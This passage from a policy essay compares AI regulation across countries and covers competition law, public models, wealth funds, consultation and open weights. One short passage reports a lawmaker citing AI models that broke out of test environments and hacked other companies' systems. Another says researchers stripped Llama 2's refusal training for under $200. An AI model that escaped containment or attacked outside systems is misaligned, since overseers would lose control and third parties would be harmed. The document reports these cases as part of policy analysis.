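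By these figures, the ban reduced children's use of social media but did not come close to ending it. Nobody yet knows whether it made them happier or safer. Researchers are following more than 4,000 young people for at least two years to find out, but they have no comparable group of Australian children who were not subject to the ban. The ban may help most if whole groups of friends leave together, as the experiments with American students suggested. With seven in ten children still on social media, that benefit will be small.

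Albanese also claims success abroad, saying that more than 20 countries have adopted or are adopting their own age limits. This is good evidence that a government can act late and still influence others, so it counts slightly against his argument that AI rules must come now, at least for harms that a government can reduce by changing who may use a service.

His record on AI is less consistent than the speech suggests. In September 2024 his government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight, but dropped the idea in December 2025 in favour of existing laws. UTS (2026), in a commentary published the day after the speech, complained that Australia had "largely dithered" since ChatGPT appeared. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, notes that the plan also created an Office of AI in the prime minister's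 own department. The office could help ministers act together, though UTS suggests it could also give lobbyists a single place to go.

### Canada and the United Nations

Canada was among the first countries to propose an AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. Critics complained that the government had consulted too few people and left the most important definitions for later. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, decided not to revive it in that form. When Leahy told the ethics committee that AI companies were repeating the social media playbook, Canada had no specific law on either frontier AI or harmful content on social media.

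The United Nations can bring together countries with very little influence over AI companies, but it can't regulate the companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel summarises research and makes no recommendations to governments. When the assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while Paraguay and the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against. The panel's summaries could still be useful to governments that have few experts of their own.

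### Lessons and laws compared

The table compares seven lessons that people commonly draw from social media with AI law as of early December 2026. It leaves out bills, voluntary agreements and general competition law.

| Lesson | US Congress | California and New York | European Union | UK, Australia and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | None, but California makes developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | Developers must test the most powerful models; regulators can run their own tests | None; UK testing is voluntary |
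| Researcher access | None | None | For large platforms and search engines | None for AI models |
| Liability | No AI law | California lets people sue over companion chatbots | Product liability covers software from 9 December 2026 | General law only |
| Whistleblower protection | No AI law | California protects staff who report catastrophic risks | Covers reports of breaches of the AI Act | General law only |
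| Privacy law | No general law | California has a general law | GDPR | General laws older than ChatGPT |
| Protection of children | Removal of intimate images, for people of any age | Safety rules for companion chatbots | Ban on AI that exploits children's vulnerability | Online safety rules cover some chatbots in the UK and Australia |
| Limits on concentration | None | None, but California plans a public computing cluster | None in the AI Act | None |

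The AI laws deal with harm and safety much more than with concentration. A company could follow every rule in the table and still own most of the market. The closest to an exception is CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned under SB 53 for universities, start-ups and others who can't afford their own. It depends on funding the state has yet to provide, and it would be tiny compared with what the large companies own.

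Lawmakers may have left concentration out of AI laws because competition authorities already have powers over it. They also try not to make it worse. California, for example, exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so a start-up with no customers yet does not need a compliance department. Even so, politicians often cite the power of a few companies when they call for AI laws, but the laws they pass deal with how those companies' products affect people.

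Researcher access is the other weak row in the table. None of these places gives independent researchers a general right to study frontier models or the records of how people use them. This gap is more surprising than the other one, because Blumenthal asked for researcher access in 2023, and Twitter and Meta have both withdrawn research tools that they once offered voluntarily.

### Money from the AI industry

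One explanation for the gap between what lawmakers say and what they enact is that the industry spends money to preserve it. Besides the lobbying by Meta and others, AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that wants light national rules and opposes most state ones, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Other politicians could see that sponsoring such a law might bring well-funded opposition in their next election.

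These sums are small for the industry. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in spring 2026, more than 500 times what Leading the Future raised in a year. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending on the 2028 election to far exceed that on the 2026 midterms.

But AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Its support doesn't prove that the rules are good, because Anthropic might benefit from rules that its smaller competitors find harder to follow.

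Wealthy companies have also lost at important moments. Those that wanted the moratorium lost by 99 votes to 1. Transformer argues that opponents of regulation who blocked action in Washington helped bring about the state laws they disliked, including SB 315, which passed in Illinois. Lobbyists have had more success weakening laws than stopping them. The vetoed liability bill in California and the smaller fines in New York fit that pattern, though Newsom and Hochul may have believed the reasons they gave.

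### China, trade and expertise

Many American politicians fear that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Some supporters of regulation share this fear, including Schiff, who writes that America can't afford to "cede ground to China" in the same essay that says Congress failed on social media. Social media rules raised this concern much less, because people didn't expect a lead in social media to bring a military advantage. The fear is a stronger reason to reject rules that slow every American developer than to reject whistleblower protection or researcher access, which hardly slow anyone.

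Smaller countries also have to consider how the United States might respond. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government that expects the same response to an AI law may decide to wait for others, as Burnham proposes to do.

Legislators also lack expertise. Schiff admits that he is "far from an expert" and doubts that all his colleagues have been studying the subject. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used to explain new technologies to members, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said the Senate was badly suited to rapid change because the founders designed it to slow things down. His explanation fits the record on social media well, but Congress can act quickly when most members agree. It passed the law to force the sale of TikTok within two months of the bill's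 introduction.

### Disagreement about the lesson

Some politicians have held back from regulating AI because they drew a different lesson from the same history. Cruz, who credits light rules with the success of the American internet, has consistently opposed broad AI regulation. But he also wrote the Take It Down Act and supports a minimum age for social media. He seems to have concluded that governments should punish specific abuses and protect children, and otherwise leave the industry alone.

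Supporters and opponents of AI regulation therefore agree on little besides children, which helps explain why both California and Australia have rules for companion chatbots while no legislature has limited the size of an AI company. Disagreement about federalism also crosses party lines. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing on 2 December over whether states should keep the lead on regulating AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants to leave room for her state's own safeguards.

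The comparison with social media may also have mattered less than politicians' speeches suggest. Blumenthal made it in 2023, but the strongest federal proposals didn't come until late 2026. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act didn't mention social media in their statements when they published its outline. Jacobs pointed instead to AI models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

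## Proposals to spread the control and gains of AI, and what they risk

AI laws mostly don't address concentration. Measures aimed at it have come from competition regulators, research budgets, tax proposals and experiments in public consultation, and they address different inequalities. Making Google open its phones to rival chatbots may reduce its market power but won't raise wages. A fund that pays every citizen a dividend spreads wealth but leaves the same people in charge of the companies.

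### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. In an ordinary competition case, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) points out, a regulator first has to prove that a company broke the law, and a remedy can take a decade. Under the DMA, the European Commission names a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, normally because the company is very large and the service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

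Six months later, the company must follow a fixed list of duties. It can't rank its own services above rivals' services, or combine people's data from different services without their consent. It must let users delete pre-installed apps and move their data elsewhere, and let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside the app store. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches (Stan, 2026, *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*).

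The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services, including Google Search, TikTok and Apple's App Store, and concludes that the Digital Markets Act is working and needs no revision. Makers of smaller browsers report a surge in use from choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser. More than 40 companies use the new rights to data, and other messaging services can now connect to WhatsApp. However, the Commission was judging its own law after only two years, and most of its evidence concerns what rivals can now do rather than how much of the market they have won. The study by Allcott and colleagues suggests that choice screens alone would change shares of the search market by little more than a percentage point.

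Fines have stayed far below the maximum. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. In July 2026 it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel and sports results in search, and €430 million for restricting what app developers could tell their customers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The two Google fines together equalled about 1 percent of its parent company's 2024 profit. Google had already begun testing changes to its search results, so the threat of larger penalties may have mattered more than the fines.

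Gatekeepers complain about the cost of complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, and some want the EU to abolish it. Users can also miss out on new features. In 2024 Apple kept several off European iPhones, saying the act's demands could force it to weaken the phones' security.

Interoperability, which lets people on competing services reach each other, is the most direct remedy for network effects. In the earlier example of two social networks, the one with 80 percent of users was worth 26 to each user and its rival 14. If people on either network could reach everyone on both, each network would be worth 30, and users could choose between them on quality. Data portability, the right to take one's own data elsewhere, helps much less, because a user's friends stay on the old service.

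The DMA requires interoperability from large messaging services, but the European Commission decided it was too early to extend the requirement to social networks. A study it had commissioned found greater technical difficulties and little demand. Opening a network also puts privacy at risk, as the Cambridge Analytica case showed.

### How far the act reaches AI and cloud computing

The list of 23 services in the April review contained no AI model or chatbot. So far the DMA affects AI mainly through services already on the list. Most people carry only one phone, so an assistant that doesn't work properly on it has trouble reaching them. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Android users will be able to start a competitor's assistant by voice from July 2027 and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in a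 chat app. From January 2027, Google must also sell anonymised search data to other search engines, including chatbots that offer search.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that five of the Android features will be open only to assistants that pass a certification scheme run by Google. Some check is reasonable, because an assistant that can act inside other apps could do a lot of damage, but this scheme gives Google a way to delay its rivals.

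The Commission is also considering whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category that legislators wrote before ChatGPT appeared. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn against an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers force AI into such older categories. They argue that rules borrowed from platforms protect individual users but don't address how AI changes public debate and the balance of power. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, states and companies, and design checks between all four. They don't claim that AI is a person, but their approach could still blur responsibility, because regulators can't fine a chatbot the way they can fine a company.

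Cloud computing may come under the act next. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) sets out why Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure should be gatekeepers even though neither meets the usual numerical thresholds. Customers find it expensive to leave, and many choose a cloud provider for its AI tools. Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reports that by October the Commission had drafted a decision and planned to adopt it in November. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties could not bind them before May 2027.

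CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* reports the objection that the Commission has almost always followed its numerical thresholds in the past, and that companies rely on them to tell whether they will be designated. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* supports the designations but warns that leaving out Google's cloud business could favour Google.

### Britain's tailored rules

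Under Britain's equivalent law, in force since January 2025, the competition regulator, the CMA, writes rules for each company rather than applying a fixed list of duties. It must first decide that the company has "strategic market status", meaning entrenched market power and a strategically important position in some digital activity. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google for search, and to Apple and Google for their mobile systems. The search designation covers Google's AI summaries and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.

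Tailored rules can avoid pointless duties, but they give a regulator more discretion and companies more room to bargain. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The CMA later examined Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and preferred voluntary commitments to designation. ICLE, an American research centre that opposes the EU's cloud designations, considers voluntary commitments more proportionate.

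### Publicly funded models

Governments can also pay for AI that private companies don't offer. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and use. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can study it much more thoroughly than most open-weight models. Apertus therefore mainly reduces inequality of knowledge, but it also gives a hospital or ministry a model that no company can withdraw.

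Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out. The Swiss team trained it on about 4,000 chips, while xAI had assembled more than 100,000 for its models in 2024. Spending on computing for frontier models has grown about threefold a year, so a country that caught up would have to triple its budget the next year to keep up. Part of the money would go to Nvidia, which made the chips in the Swiss supercomputer.

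Many public services don't need the best model, but a government could download a Chinese or American model for free that is stronger than its own. The case for building one therefore depends on how much the government values control over the training.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies make a binding promise, long before they become extremely profitable, to give away part of any profits that are large compared with the whole world economy. Their example schedule works like income tax brackets. A company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the part of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

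If the world produces $100 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion, it keeps all of the first $100 billion and gives away

0.01 × $900 billion + 0.20 × $1,000 billion = $209 billion.

That is about a tenth of its profit, or $26 for each of 8 billion people. A company that made a profit of $100 billion, as Google's parent did in 2024, would give nothing.

Companies might sign because the promise costs them little while profits on that scale are unlikely. In The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, doubts that they would have much reason to honour it later. OpenAI's history supports her doubt. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the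 non-profit received a stake of about 26 percent instead.

Huang also objects that the windfall clause and a universal basic income would leave people dependent on payments without giving them a say in the economy. She prefers "pre-distribution", or giving people education, capital and shares in ownership before AI has changed who earns what. Pre-distribution does not depend on a powerful company's goodwill, but governments would have to pay for it before most of the gains existed.

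### Public wealth funds and taxes

A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of AI companies' returns. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, and each received $1,000 in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI produces. Six months earlier, Anthropic had listed sovereign wealth funds and taxes on AI use as options to study.

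The payments would be small unless AI companies became far more valuable. A fund that owned a tenth of companies worth $10 trillion, and paid out 4 percent a year, would distribute $40 billion, or about $118 for each of 340 million Americans. If the companies became worth twenty times as much, each person would get about $2,350 a year, still much less than a wage. If the fund bought its shares at the market price, the founders and early investors would keep everything they had already gained.

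A government that owns part of an AI company earns more when that company dominates its market, so it has less reason to break the company up or slow it down. Drago and Laine's comparison of AI with oil suggests another danger, that a state funded by AI revenue would no longer need its people's work. Paying the money directly to citizens helps with this, because voters notice when a politician cuts their dividend.

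Taxes don't depend on companies' promises. Since 2020 Britain has charged a 2 percent tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. A tax on revenue reaches companies that report their profits in other countries, but those companies can pass it on to their customers. Google added 2 percent to the price of advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon added 2 percent to its fees for British sellers.

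A tax on computing would raise money even from AI companies that make no profit, but it would make AI more expensive for schools and hospitals. A tax on profits would avoid this, though companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes. Countries that tax American companies also risk retaliation, which led Canada to abandon its digital services tax.

### Giving the public a say

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wants the people AI affects to help write the rules for it. In testimony to the Senate of Canada (2026), Tang described how Taiwan responded in 2024 to scam advertisements made with AI. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, then chose a group of 447 people that matched the wider population. They met at tables of ten, with AI as a facilitator, and an idea went forward only if its author persuaded the rest of the table.

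The government adopted ideas that more than 85 percent of participants supported. It made platforms jointly liable for fraud, required checks on advertisers' identities, and slowed connections to foreign platforms that ignored the liability rules. Tang says advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 90 percent during 2025.

The fall suggests that liability and identity checks work, but it doesn't show that Taiwan needed an assembly to think of them. The assembly may have been more useful for persuading the public that the rules were not censorship. Even so, people who answer such a message may care more about the subject than others of the same age and region.

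For AI, Tang proposes a right to know when an AI system influences decisions about jobs or public services, and to challenge the result. Tang also wants independent audits, rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and public contracts that don't lock governments in to one supplier. These measures would reduce the imbalance between a job applicant and an employer that uses AI, but would do little to limit the size of AI companies.

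Companies have also tried consultation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which Huang co-founded, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic chose the question and was free to ignore the answers. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, told Huang's panel that tools for such consultation had existed for about a decade but were not widely used. Governments and companies have little reason to consult the public if the answer might limit them.

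### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

A law that makes AI safer can also make the industry more concentrated. If a licence for an advanced model requires $20 million of tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of that revenue on the licence. A start-up with $40 million in revenue spends half, and might sell itself to the larger company. The GDPR's effect on small advertising vendors is a reason to take this risk seriously.

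In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law that would make frontier developers assess risks and admit outside evaluators. The law would also make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and let the government block training it considered too risky. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit the industry. He has some grounds for suspicion, because some of the companies best able to afford the rules were asking for them. Anthropic had the leading public model, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

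Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main requirements, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. Anthropic's motives also don't settle whether its plan is good, just as a seat belt law saves lives even though seat belt makers profit from it.

The plan's effect on competition depends on who has to wait. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. If only the leading companies waited 60 to 90 days, their followers could close most of that gap. The best open-weight model is also Chinese, and an American law would not directly bind its developer. The wait would therefore be a poor way for Anthropic to protect its lead. The power to block training gives Sacks's charge more support, because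 officials could use it against a challenger and spare an established company.

### The case for and against open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads control more widely than most other measures do. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Nobody could do the same to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Open weights also let researchers experiment without permission and give customers an alternative when a company raises its prices.

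Nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

A small chance of misuse adds up when many people have a model. If each holder of a dangerous model independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.05 percent with five holders and more than 99.99 percent with 100,000. But five holders might use the model to dominate everyone else, which 100,000 separate holders could hardly do.

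The better choice therefore depends on the kind of harm. If one person could use a model to make a pathogen that kills millions, the number of people who have it matters most. If defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, as they can with much software, wide access may make everyone safer.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and closed models. They found too little research to judge this for most kinds of misuse. Models have improved a lot since then, so a finding that one model adds little risk may not apply to the next.

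### Thresholds, free testing and delayed release

Lawmakers usually try to protect small developers with thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb is

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that make up the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, a little under two-thirds of the threshold.

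Computing thresholds become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that once required ten times the threshold could be reached below it after about 27 months. Lowering the threshold at the same rate would keep dangerous models covered, but would also cover more and more small developers.

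A threshold based on revenue protects new companies better, but misses well-funded companies with no sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A rule for companies that exceed either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold would cover such a company and still exempt a typical start-up.

Governments could also test models for free, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does for some companies. This would remove much of the cost that falls hardest on small developers, but they would still have to wait for the results, which is harder for a start-up with six months of money left than for Google.

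Another compromise is to give defenders a model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If open models reach the same level four to ten months later, defenders have that long to prepare. The delay is less useful against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine could take longer. Early access also lets one company decide who gets protection first, though a public regulator could make that choice instead.
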